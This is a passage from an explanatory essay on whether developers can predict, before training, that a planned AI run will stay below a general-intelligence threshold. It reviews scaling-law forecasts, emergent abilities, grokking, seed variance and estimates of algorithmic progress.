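Here σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, g is the score at the bottom of the curve, h is the difference between the top and bottom scores, m is the loss at the midpoint, and s sets the steepness. Since a lower loss means a higher score, s is negative.

With invented values of g = 25%, h = 70%, s = −20 and m = 0.80, a model with a loss of 0.80 scores 60%. If its loss turns out to be 0.78, it scores 67%. A small error in the predicted loss can thus become a large error in the predicted score. The constants must also be fitted separately for each combination of model and benchmark.

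To fit both steps with little compute, developers can train a "ladder", a series of small models of increasing size that use the same recipe as the planned model. In a 2024 test, a ladder that used about 1% of the target models' compute predicted the scores of models with 7 and 13 billion parameters to within two percentage points on four multiple-choice benchmarks. A smaller ladder gave worse predictions.

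Researchers can also skip the loss and predict scores directly from the training budget. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), at Apple, found that this works better for larger models because errors no longer build up over two steps. Their simplest formula assumes a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters. The ladder's developers had found the opposite on the two benchmarks they cared about most, so neither method seems best everywhere.

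*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the formula with a neural network that learns from the training histories of many openly available models. The network predicted accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves. It needs accuracy scores from earlier in a model's training, so a developer could use it to monitor a run in progress but not to predict the run's accuracy before it starts.

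### Predicting from other models' scores

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used existing models instead of training new ones. They collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families (sets of models of different sizes that share a recipe) on common benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, programming and everyday reasoning.

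The scores turned out to move together. If one model is much better than another at mathematics, it is usually better at other things too. Three combinations of the scores accounted for about 97% of the variation between models, and the first, a kind of general ability, accounted for nearly 80%. Within each family, this general ability rose steadily with the logarithm of compute. In simplified form,

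S = θ × log(C) + ν

where S is the ability, C is the compute, and θ and ν are constants that differ from family to family. A second formula, which is the same for all families, converts S into a score on a harder task.

Ruan and colleagues fitted the formulas to 47 models, each trained with at most 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, and predicted the results of 30 stronger ones. They also published predictions for models that didn't exist yet, and later checked them against 20 new models. The predictions were accurate on several tasks that earlier researchers had considered unpredictable. With the same approach, they used models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict GPT-4's performance on agent tasks, which require many actions in a row.

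These impressive predictions start from a model's benchmark scores, whereas an exclusion argument made before training can use only a budget and a plan. When Ruan and colleagues used training compute alone as the input, their predictions for stronger models were much worse, probably because families differ so much in how much capability they gain per FLOP. The developers of a new family can learn θ and ν only by training some smaller members, such as a ladder, and would then have to assume that both stay the same up to full size.

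| Method | What the prediction needs | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step ladder | Small models trained with the planned recipe | Within 2 points on four benchmarks |
| S-shaped curve from loss | Losses and scores of earlier models | 3.56 points on average over 66 tasks |
| Learned predictor | Accuracy earlier in training, plus losses on individual tokens | 1.99 points on average over 66 tasks |
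| Observational scaling law | Benchmark scores of the model or its family | Accurate for 30 stronger models; much worse from compute alone |

The errors in the table aren't directly comparable, since the tasks and models differ. An average also hides large misses. An average error of 3.56 points over 66 tasks could mean that 64 predictions were off by 2 points and the other two by more than 50.

### Why some scores are hard to predict

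In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) trace part of the difficulty to how multiple-choice tests work. They followed individual questions through each stage of scoring, using five model families and twelve benchmarks.

Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 2% and each of three wrong answers 1%. The rest goes to words that aren't among the choices. The right answer has the highest probability of the four choices, so the model gets the question right. A larger model gives the right answer 6% but one plausible wrong answer 8%. The larger model gets the question wrong, even though it is three times as likely to produce the right answer and has a lower loss on it.

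On a benchmark of school science questions, Schaeffer and colleagues measured how closely the score on each question correlated with compute. When the score was the logarithm of the right answer's probability, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. When they divided that probability by the total for all the available answers, the correlation was above 0.75 for only about 40%. Scoring each question as right or wrong weakened the correlation further. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

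Predicting the score therefore requires predicting the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the right one. Schaeffer and colleagues think scaling laws for wrong answers may be possible. They also found that the Brier score, which gives partial credit for probabilities, has the same problem because it also depends on the wrong answers.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. Only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the other 28, performance got worse, went up and down, was very noisy, showed no trend, or improved suddenly.

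Results could also depend on choices that seem unimportant. Researchers often compare models trained on different collections of text by measuring their loss on a third collection, and changing this third collection could reverse which training data seemed better. Lourie and colleagues also compared two studies that shared ten tasks and found different trends on three of them. On one test of common sense, scores in one study rose and fell as the models improved, while in the other they followed a clean curve. The studies differed in details such as the number of answer choices.

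Some of the failures may come from too little data rather than from the tasks. One reading-comprehension task showed no trend in the study whose models had similar losses, but it did show a trend in the other study, whose models had a wider range of losses. Lourie and colleagues accept that better methods might overcome the difficulties. Averages over dozens of tasks tend to be more predictable than individual tasks, although an average can hide a large gain in one ability.

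*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of this work, reports that models trained on the same data to the same loss have similar abilities, even if they differ in size, design or the way they split text into tokens. A developer who trains a ladder of smaller models on the same mix of data as the planned model can therefore rely on loss much more than someone comparing models from different companies.

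### The Direct Approach

In 2023, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch proposed a way to infer general ability from a model's loss without a benchmark. Their Direct Approach estimates how low the loss must be before an expert can't distinguish the model's writing from a person's. They argue that if a model can write scientific papers that experts can't distinguish from real ones, it can probably do the thinking that goes into them.

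The calculation starts from L − E, the amount by which the model's loss exceeds that of a perfect predictor of human text. Imagine an ideal judge who knows exactly how likely a person and the model each are to write any given text. As the judge reads something a person wrote, the evidence that it isn't the model's grows by L − E per token on average, measured as the logarithm of the odds. To reach odds of 100 to 1, the judge needs a total of ln(100), or about 4.6, so the number of tokens required is

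k = 4.6 / (L − E)

With the corrected Chinchilla formula, k is 32 tokens for a run of 10^24 FLOP and 73 for a run of 10^26. Real judges are slower, so Epoch AI multiplies k by a slowdown factor with a median of 53. It got this factor by polling its own staff and calls it perhaps the most subjective number in the model. The adjusted values are about 1,700 and 3,900 tokens. For comparison, Epoch puts the average scientific paper at about 5,600 tokens.

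As *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* points out, halving L − E doubles the time a judge needs. Under the corrected formula, halving L − E takes about 49 times as much compute, so the estimate depends enormously on how long the imitation has to last. Epoch's 80% range for this length is 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. Keeping the odds at 100 to 1 and the slowdown factor at 53, the formula gives:

| Length of text the judge can't identify (tokens) | Compute (FLOP) |
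|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2 × 10^24 |
| 5,600 | 8 × 10^26 |
| 20,000 | 10^30 |
| 222,000 | 7 × 10^35 |

Epoch used the original constants, so its figures differ from these. The uncertainty is even greater than the table shows. For 20,000 tokens, L − E has to fall to about 0.012, which is less than half the standard error of E. The slowdown factor could also be five times higher or lower. And the formula describes ordinary internet text, while the task is scientific writing.

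Even if all these numbers were exact, the result would be an upper bound on the compute needed. *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* explains that a model can be better than any human and still be easy to distinguish from one. A program that proves theorems in an unmistakably mechanical style would fail the judge's test but could still do the mathematics. Developers might also find a way to produce good reasoning that takes less compute than training a model to imitate people.

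Epoch calls the figure a "soft" upper bound and thinks it is unlikely to be more than a few orders of magnitude too high if today's kind of language model remains dominant. To allow for a possible overestimate, it moved its estimates towards 10^25 FLOP, reducing the distance in orders of magnitude by two sevenths, so an initial estimate of 10^32 becomes 10^30. Epoch also published a review by the forecaster Nuño Sempere, who described the result as a forecast of an upper bound, conditional on scaling laws continuing to hold.

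Suppose the Direct Approach gives 10^30 FLOP and a company plans a run of 10^26. The run is ten thousand times too small to train a model that imitates scientists in this way for that long. But 10^30 is only an upper bound, so the gap doesn't rule out general intelligence. The reduction by two sevenths doesn't rule it out either, because it is a judgement about how far the bound is probably above the compute needed.

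### What a ceiling claim needs

To exclude a run, a developer has to predict the highest score the model might plausibly reach, not the most likely one. This limit is the upper end of a one-sided prediction interval. If the most likely score is 60% and the 95% limit is 72%, the model has a 5% chance of scoring above 72%. The developer should compare the 72% with the threshold.

A developer can set the limit using the errors in its past predictions. Suppose it has made 19 similar predictions, each for a model with a hundred times the compute of the models used to predict it, and the worst underestimate was 12 points. If the new prediction is no different in kind, it has a 1 in 20 chance of being the worst underestimate of the twenty, so adding 12 points to it gives a 95% limit. But few developers have trained that many large models, and a run larger than any before it may well differ in kind.

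*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) comes closer to predicting a run's ceiling than most work on scaling, because it estimates the best performance attainable with a given amount of compute instead of the average. However, this estimate describes only the models that developers have trained so far.

Expert opinion is a poor substitute for a record of tested predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert it surveyed is substantially underestimating progress. Benchmark progress across the field also reflects bigger budgets and new methods, so the finding isn't a test of scaling laws for one fixed method. Still, if a developer sets the limit by asking experts how far a model could exceed the prediction,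 their answers may well be too low.

The limit also applies only if the planned run uses the same data, model design and training procedure as the smaller models, and the developer commits to these before the run. If the developer later adds a large collection of mathematical proofs to the data, the smaller models' results no longer predict what the larger model will do. Post-training can change scores a great deal without any change to the main run, so the smaller models need the same post-training as the planned one. Otherwise, the claim has to be limited to the model before post-training.

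Finally, the predicted score must have a known link to T. In the earlier example, T requires 80% of the tasks in fifty professions overall and at least 60% in each. A reliable prediction that the model will get 70% on school science questions doesn't show how it would do as an accountant. The developer would have to predict scores on the professional tasks themselves, or show from many existing models that those with a certain science score always fail at accounting.

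Because T requires 60% in every profession, the developer can show that the model will be below T by setting a firm upper limit on its success rate in just one, even if most of the others are unpredictable, as long as nobody can easily fix the weakness after training. But the smaller models must do well enough in that profession to show a trend. If each of them fails all of a thousand accounting tasks, their success rates are probably below 0.3%, and the developer has no trend to extend to a model with a thousand times the compute.

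## Emergent abilities and what they do to the prediction

A developer can predict a large model's score from smaller ones only if the smaller models' scores show a trend. On some tasks, the smaller models all score at the level of random guessing, and then a larger model of the same design does far better. Researchers call this emergence, and it could undermine any attempt to rule out general intelligence in a large run based on the results of small ones.

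### Abilities that appeared at scale

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. The paper collects cases from several model families, mostly tasks that a model attempts after seeing a few solved examples in its input. The table gives the training compute at which performance rose above chance.

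| Task | Model family | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers | Gopher | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Word in Context, a test of word meaning | PaLM | 2.5 × 10^24 |

These results are old. Google's PaLM is from 2022, and the largest training runs of 2025 and 2026 probably used 40 to 400 times as much compute as PaLM.

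The compute at which an ability appeared varied between model families. Google's LaMDA models needed about 10^23 FLOP for the simpler arithmetic, roughly four times as much as GPT-3. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, a mid-sized PaLM model beat chance although larger LaMDA and GPT-3 models didn't. The figures are also imprecise because the largest GPT-3 model used 13 times as much compute as the second largest, so an ability that only the largest one has could have appeared anywhere in between.

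Results on the Word in Context task show how an exclusion argument can go wrong. Given one solved example, every GPT-3 and Chinchilla model failed to beat chance, including models trained with 3 × 10^23 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was to blame, and suggested training a different kind of model of similar size. Google kept the same basic design but trained its largest PaLM model with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and that model beat chance. Anyone who had ruled out success at that scale because of the earlier failures would have been wrong.

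Suppose four small models, trained with 10^20 to 10^23 FLOP, score 25%, 26%, 24% and 25% on a test with four choices per question. A line through these points predicts about 25% for a run of 10^25 FLOP. But the small models would have scored the same if the ability first appeared at 10^24 FLOP, so their scores put no useful upper limit on the larger model's score.

Training techniques can be emergent too. Wei and colleagues describe a way to fine-tune models (train them further on chosen examples) to follow instructions. It made models trained with up to 7 × 10^21 FLOP worse and those trained with about 10^23 better. A developer who tried it only on small models would have concluded that it was useless for large ones.

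### Jumps that come from the scoring

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a task has ten steps, and an answer counts only if every step is right. If the model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that it gets all n steps right is

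p^n

For ten steps, steady improvement then looks like this:

| Accuracy per step | Steps right on average | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |

Between the first two models, accuracy per step rises by 30 percentage points and the final score by 11. Between the last two, accuracy per step rises by only 15 points, but the final score rises by 49. Looking only at the final score therefore makes the ability seem to appear suddenly.

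A small test makes the leap look sharper. On 200 questions, the weakest model has an 82% chance of getting none fully right. On 10,000 questions, it would get about ten fully right, enough to show that it has some ability.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on four GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted only exact answers, performance on the longer answers jumped with model size. When they scored the same answers by how many symbols would have to change to make each one correct, performance improved smoothly. They also generated more test questions and found that even the small models beat chance on exact answers. As the formula predicts, accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer. The formula assumes that mistakes are independent, which the researchers acknowledge isn't true.

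They then looked at BIG-Bench, where at most 5 of the 39 preferred scoring methods showed any sign of emergence. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that an earlier researcher marked by hand appeared under one of two methods, exact match or right-or-wrong multiple choice. For LaMDA, the jumps disappeared when they replaced right-or-wrong scoring with the partial-credit Brier score. At least 220 tasks, about 40 scoring methods and about 10 model families also give nearly 90,000 combinations in which a jump could turn up by chance.

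Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. For example, a set of networks learned to reconstruct photographs with steadily falling error. When the researchers counted only the photographs whose error was below a cutoff, the steady improvement appeared as a sudden ability.

Some emergent abilities may still be real, and Schaeffer and colleagues don't deny it. Wei and colleagues had already considered the scoring explanation and found it incomplete, because some jumps occurred on tasks with a single choice and no chain of steps. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers fell even while the scores stayed near chance, but they couldn't use this to predict when the scores would rise. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models*, from October 2026, still treats it as disputed whether abilities emerge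 suddenly.

### When the threshold is all-or-nothing

In an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), Schaeffer presents the result as reassuring about the risk of unpredictable abilities in larger models. Quanta Magazine reports that other scientists think the work doesn't fully dispel the idea of emergence. For an exclusion argument, how reassuring the result is depends on what the threshold T measures.

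If T is a threshold on the average share of steps a system gets right, smooth progress per step means smooth progress towards T. But the thresholds in most exclusion arguments apply to finished work. A tax return with one wrong total is wrong, and a program that crashes on its last line doesn't work. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about policy, where the measure that matters may be inherently all-or-nothing.

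Suppose T requires a system to complete 80% of tasks that have a hundred steps each. With 95% accuracy per step, it completes 0.6% of them. At 99% it completes 37%, and at 99.8% it completes 82% and passes T. The jump in completed tasks is a real change in what the system can do for its users, even though the accuracy per step rose gradually.

Measuring accuracy per step still helps, because a developer who sees it rising steadily can use the formula to predict a jump that the flat final scores would have hidden. But a small error in the predicted accuracy per step becomes a large error in the predicted share of tasks completed. If the developer predicts 97% per step and the model reaches 99%, it completes 37% of the tasks instead of the expected 5%.

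The assumption that steps are independent also fails in real work, because a model that checks its work can fix some of its mistakes. If it makes a mistake on 5% of steps but finds and fixes 80% of those mistakes, its effective accuracy per step is 99%, which raises its completion rate on hundred-step tasks from 0.6% to 37%. A prediction based on single-step accuracy would leave out this improvement unless the developer had also measured how well the smaller models correct themselves.

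### Finer measurements and loss thresholds

The simplest fix is to measure performance more finely, as OpenAI did for GPT-4 when it predicted pass rates from many attempts at each programming problem. If a model fails all of a thousand ten-step tasks, its success rate is probably below 0.3%. Under the formula, its accuracy per step could still be as high as 56%, because 0.56^10 is about 0.3%. Scoring each step separately would measure that accuracy directly and show whether larger models do better.

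Partial credit doesn't always reveal a trend, though. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models on one collection of English and Chinese text and tested them on twelve tasks. On eight tasks, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, the Chinese exam C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of a school mathematics test), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. The threshold was the same for models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters.

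Du and colleagues also scored MMLU and C-Eval by the probability of the right answer and by the Brier score, and the threshold remained. The Brier score did improve before the threshold, but the early models did no better than the 0.75 that a model gets by giving each of four answers a probability of 25%. They had probably learned only to be less confident in their guesses. A smooth curve can therefore show progress in something other than the ability being tested. This could explain some of the smooth improvement that Schaeffer and colleagues found with the Brier score.

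Knowing the loss threshold η for an ability would be very useful for excluding a run. The ability is absent while the loss is above η and grows as the loss falls below it. If η is 2.2 and a developer reliably predicts a loss of 2.4 on the same data, the model won't have the ability when its main training ends. Scaling laws predict loss well, so the developer could use them without predicting a test score.

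But Du and colleagues know that the threshold is a loss of 2.2 only because some of their models reached a lower loss. They also trained 28 smaller models on up to 500 billion tokens each, and these stayed close to chance on the four difficult tasks. Someone with only those models would not have known that a threshold existed or where it was. Nobody has observed the loss at which general intelligence appears, if there is one.

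Losses on different collections of text aren't directly comparable, so the loss of 2.2 can't be used directly in the Chinchilla formula. Du and colleagues considered few model designs, and they note that further training on instructions can improve scores on MMLU and the mathematics problems. They also warn that larger models may have no further thresholds. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that loss thresholds for advanced reasoning or strategic planning could one day give developers warning during a training run, if researchers learn to identify them reliably.

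### Revealing an ability early by fine-tuning

Snell and colleagues looked for the threshold before any model had reached it. They found that fine-tuning a model on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models, which have a higher loss. Fine-tuning on more examples made it appear in even weaker models.

They turned this into a prediction in three steps. First, they took saved copies of a model with 3 billion parameters from different points in its training, all of which scored about as badly as random guessing, and fine-tuned each copy on different numbers of examples. Then they fitted a curve for how the threshold moves with the number of examples:

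η(m) = k × (log m)^a + c

Here m is the number of examples, and k, a and c are constants. They then extended the curve down to the few examples a user would put in a prompt, which gives the threshold for a model without fine-tuning. They checked the result against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

The predicted threshold was within 0.1 of the true loss on all four benchmarks. To test how far ahead the method can predict, Snell and colleagues repeated the prediction without the best-trained copies.

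| Benchmark | How far ahead the method worked, in compute |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| School mathematics problems | 3.9 times |
| CoLA, a test of grammar | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning | 1.9 times |

They compare this with the factor of 1,000 in OpenAI's predictions for GPT-4, which concerned an ability the smaller models already had. If a planned run is a hundred times larger than any model available for fine-tuning, no result in the table supports a prediction about it.

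The tolerance of 0.1 would also be too loose for a large run. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, raising compute from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP lowers the loss by only 0.08. The comparison is rough because the losses are measured on different text, but an error of 0.1 at that scale could mean misjudging the compute needed by more than a hundredfold.

Snell and colleagues also tried their method on APPS, a set of hard programming problems on which Meta's Llama 2 models scored at most 0.16%. They predicted that the ability to solve them would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. The largest Llama 2 model had 70 billion, so they couldn't check the prediction.

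The method needs examples of the task, so it can't predict an ability that nobody thought to test. Fine-tuning may also work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills. If fine-tuning reveals an ability in a model that seemed to lack it, a user may be able to do the same after release, so the fine-tuned model's threshold may be the one that matters for ruling out a run.

### Equal compute, different abilities

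Developers usually train one large model of each size. If they trained it again with the same data and compute but a different seed, its abilities might differ. The seed is a number that determines the model's random starting parameters and the random order of its training data.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes, the models split into two groups, one that had learned to add longer numbers and one that mostly failed. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size, but the most common result jumped from failure to success, so a researcher who trains one model per size will usually see a jump. The split remained when the team measured error on a continuous scale, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain it.

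They found something similar in language models. Training from scratch hundreds of times would have been too expensive, so they made 80 copies of a model with half a billion parameters, reset the final layers of each, and trained them further on a mix of news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of that mix, one group of copies scored near zero because they never learned the answer format, and the other scored 25% or more. A model with 1.5 billion parameters consistently scored about as well as random guessing or better.

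This matters because R is the least compute that can reach a threshold, which may be less than the amount that usually does. Suppose 5% of runs at a certain size succeed. A developer who trains one model will probably see it fail, and one who trains five has a 77% chance of seeing them all fail. But R is at most the compute of one such run, and a developer who trains sixty models has a 95% chance of at least one success. In the addition experiments, successful runs first appeared at sizes well below the one where most runs succeeded. Below the smallest of those sizes, no run succeeded, so training more seeds there would have given no warning.

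Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked inside models for the cause of emergence. They studied ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, on simple tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence. The ability to do a task appeared abruptly, at a different point in each run, and in some of the smaller models it never appeared. Larger models acquired it earlier on average.

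The jumps coincided with changes in attention patterns, which determine how much each earlier token contributes to a prediction. Baherwani and colleagues copied the patterns from a model just after a jump into the version saved just before it, and recovered most of the new ability. In an artificial task where they knew the right pattern, building it into the network made learning smooth and almost immediate. Without the built-in pattern, the network had enough capacity for the task but was slow to learn the pattern. A model's score may therefore stay flat because the right pattern is hard to find, and a better design could shorten the search without extra compute.

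Delayed generalisation, or grokking, also weakens the link between compute and ability. A network first memorises its training examples and fails on new ones. After much more training, it suddenly succeeds on nearly all of the new ones. According to *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026), researchers first documented this in 2022 on tasks such as modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. Anyone who tested the network during the delay would conclude that it couldn't learn the rule.

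The length of the delay depends on the network's initial weights. In *Let Me Grok for You*, Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025) first trained a weaker model and copied its embeddings, the numbers that represent each input, into the target network. This eliminated the delay on the tasks they tested. So after two runs of equal length, one network may have only memorised its examples while the other has learned the rule. Training the weaker model also takes compute, which a full count would include.

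Most of this evidence comes from small networks. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) cites research that reports grokking in the main training of a large language model, with different fields improving at different times, often well after the training loss had levelled off. If this is common, it weakens the case for loss thresholds, because an ability can appear with hardly any change in the loss.

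Reinforcement learning can produce the same plateau and jump. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes models with 4 and 14 billion parameters that were trained on programming puzzles and on code to simulate bouncing balls. For a long time they almost never solved a problem completely, and then their success rate rose sharply. A likely reason is that training can strengthen only behavior that earns a reward, so it can do little before the first successes. So a short trial of reinforcement learning that achieves nothing is weak evidence that a longer one would also fail.

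### Three meanings of "unpredictable"

People who call emergent abilities unpredictable can mean three different things, and they have different consequences for an exclusion argument.

Sometimes they mean that nobody has predicted the ability in practice. This makes predictions less accurate, but not impossible. If the best method works only four times ahead in compute, a developer planning a much larger jump needs a very high upper limit on the model's score and a large safety margin. That limit may be above T, and then the developer can't exclude the run, but a better method could lower it.

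Others mean that the chosen score doesn't reveal the ability in advance. Wei and colleagues' definition implies at least this, since it concerns what one can predict by extrapolating from the performance of smaller models. If an ability is emergent in this sense, an argument that rests on flat scores alone fails, however many small models the developer tests. The argument can still work if it adds another measurement, such as accuracy per step, that shows a trend and has a known link to T.

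The strongest claim is that an ability is unpredictable in principle, meaning that no measurement before the run could reveal it. If true, this would defeat every argument that rules out general intelligence by extrapolating from small models to a larger one, even if the argument includes a safety margin. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* comes close to this claim when it concludes that nobody can expect or calculate the sudden jump of grokking in advance. Grokking surprised the researchers who discovered it, but that doesn't show that no calculation could have predicted it.

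There is some evidence that such predictions are possible. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) used warning signs inside the network to predict when abilities would appear in individual runs of small language models and simple grokking systems. One sign gave a false alarm in all ten runs where Howe had prevented the ability from emerging, but a stricter combination of signs gave none in 33 such runs. The work is a single-author preprint, and a calibration fitted in one setting didn't carry over to others. Because the method relies on signs from a run in progress, it could help a developer stop a run but not rule one out before it starts.

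Seed variation doesn't establish unpredictability in principle either. A developer may be unable to tell whether a particular run will succeed but still estimate that 3% of such runs would. The exclusion argument then has to state a probability instead of a certainty. However, an estimate based on runs just below the size where the first ones succeed would be zero, which would be badly wrong for a slightly larger model.

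None of this weakens the argument from precedent much. In the earlier example of a university that trains an ordinary transformer with 10^23 FLOP, many larger models of the same kind already exist. An ability that appears only above 10^23 FLOP with this method won't appear in the university's model, and one that appears below it has probably already shown up in the larger models. An unusual seed could still make the university's model somewhat better than expected, but general intelligence would require the seed to produce something that none of the larger models had.

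## How better algorithms lower the compute requirement

Researchers keep finding better ways to train, so a FLOP in a planned run usually produces more ability than it did in the models used to estimate the requirement R. Comparing the run's compute directly with R leaves out this improvement. An R estimated from 2024 methods is therefore probably too high for a 2026 run. It could be about nine times too high or more than three thousand times too high, depending on which estimate of progress is right.

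### Efficiency and effective compute

Researchers measure gains in algorithmic efficiency by holding performance fixed and counting the operations needed to reach it. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) did this for AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. By 2019, developers could train a network to the same accuracy with 44 times fewer operations, so efficiency had doubled about every 16 months. Moore's law, a rule of thumb for progress in computer chips, would have given an 11-fold gain over the same period.

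Effective compute is the number of FLOP multiplied by the efficiency gain over a reference method. If a company's methods are five times as efficient as those of 2023, its run of 10^25 FLOP has an effective compute of 5 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023 terms. To compare the run with a value of R based on 2023 methods, one can either multiply the run's compute by five or divide R by five. Comparing the raw figures would make the run look five times further from the threshold than it is.

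Some of the gain comes from better training data rather than from algorithms in the strict sense, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that data probably accounts for most of it. Developers used to train on barely sorted web pages, but now they filter the text heavily and add text written by other models. They also use distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of BERT, the language model it imitated, with about 3% of the training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT itself.

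### Measuring the rate

One way to estimate the rate is to add time to a scaling law. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, started from the Chinchilla formula, which predicts loss from the number of parameters N and training tokens D. They replaced these with effective quantities that grow every year even if the real ones don't:

N_eff = N × e^(p(Y − Y0))

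D_eff = D × e^(q(Y − Y0))

Y is the year of publication, Y0 is a reference year, and p and q are the rates of progress. Since training takes about 6ND operations, effective compute grows at the rate p + q. For example, if better methods double the effective size every 24 months and the effective data every 12 months, effective compute doubles every 8 months.

Fitting the formula to more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023 gave an estimate that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a fall by a factor of 2.7 a year, which people usually round to 3.

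The other way is to measure how much less compute newer models need to match older ones. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) did this for models released from 2023 to 2025, scoring each by its average on ten benchmarks. For each of a series of scores, it drew a line through the models that had reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model. The slope of the line gives the yearly fall in the compute requirement. The median across the scores was a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average was about 60.

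Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined both ideas. They put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale of capability and assumed that

capability = k × ln(FLOP) + b

where k is how much capability extra compute buys and b is the quality of the method. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the method is the same within each family. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. With an average k of 0.168, a given capability needs e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times less compute each year. But k varied a lot between the three families, and the estimates ranged from 1 to 50 times.

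The rate was a factor of about 9 per year when measured on the models with the best methods at each date instead of the most capable models. This measure is closer to what premise 2 requires, because R is the least compute that any method in the class needs.

| Source | Method | Yearly fall in the requirement | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Scaling law with a time term | 3 times | 1.8 to 6.3 |
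| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Capability scale, with k from Llama models | 6 times | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI | Cheapest model at each score | 16 or 60 times | 2 to 200, around the author's own estimate of 20 |
| Epoch AI | Judgement based on all of these | 10 times | 2 to 50 |

### Why the estimates differ

The estimates partly measure different things. The lowest estimate covers only the main training run and stops in 2023, before developers began using large-scale reinforcement learning to train models that reason at length. The later estimates include some of the gains from that training.

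MIRI's figures also measure catching up to a level that some model has already reached. This is easier than getting there first, because followers know that it can be done and can train on the first model's output (distillation). Developers at the frontier can't distill an ability that no model has, so the slower frontier rate is a better guide for a threshold that no model has reached. Once one model reaches it, the faster catch-up rate applies, and a run that was far too small in January may be large enough by December. If GPT-6 Astra is generally intelligent, the faster rate already applies.

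Estimates of how fast algorithms improve also depend on the level of performance chosen. On one image-recognition benchmark, they can vary about tenfold between an easy level and a difficult one, according to *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022). Early models could reach an easy level just by using more compute, so later methods had less to save. General intelligence is presumably a difficult level, so rates measured on easy tasks may be too low for it.

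The data are also limited. In MIRI's results, the compute needed for a score of 45 fell by a factor of about 30,000 a year, while for a score of 50 it fell by a factor of 2.1, based on only two models. The method selects the model that used the least compute at each score, so one mistaken compute figure can change the whole trend line. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic called the method unreliable but predicted a roughly thirteenfold fall over the next year for one score. The critic also noted that newer models may have been trained specifically for the benchmarks, and that many of them use much more computation per answer.

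The lower estimates also have problems. Compute grew while methods improved between 2012 and 2023, so their effects are hard to separate. The 2024 formula also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. According to Epoch AI, the researcher Parker Whitfill objects that, because of this assumption, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than estimated.

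*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three sources that all give rates of improvement of about 3 to 4x per year. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because one estimate concerns the main training run, another is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the third is based on the prices of running finished models.

### Gains that grow with scale

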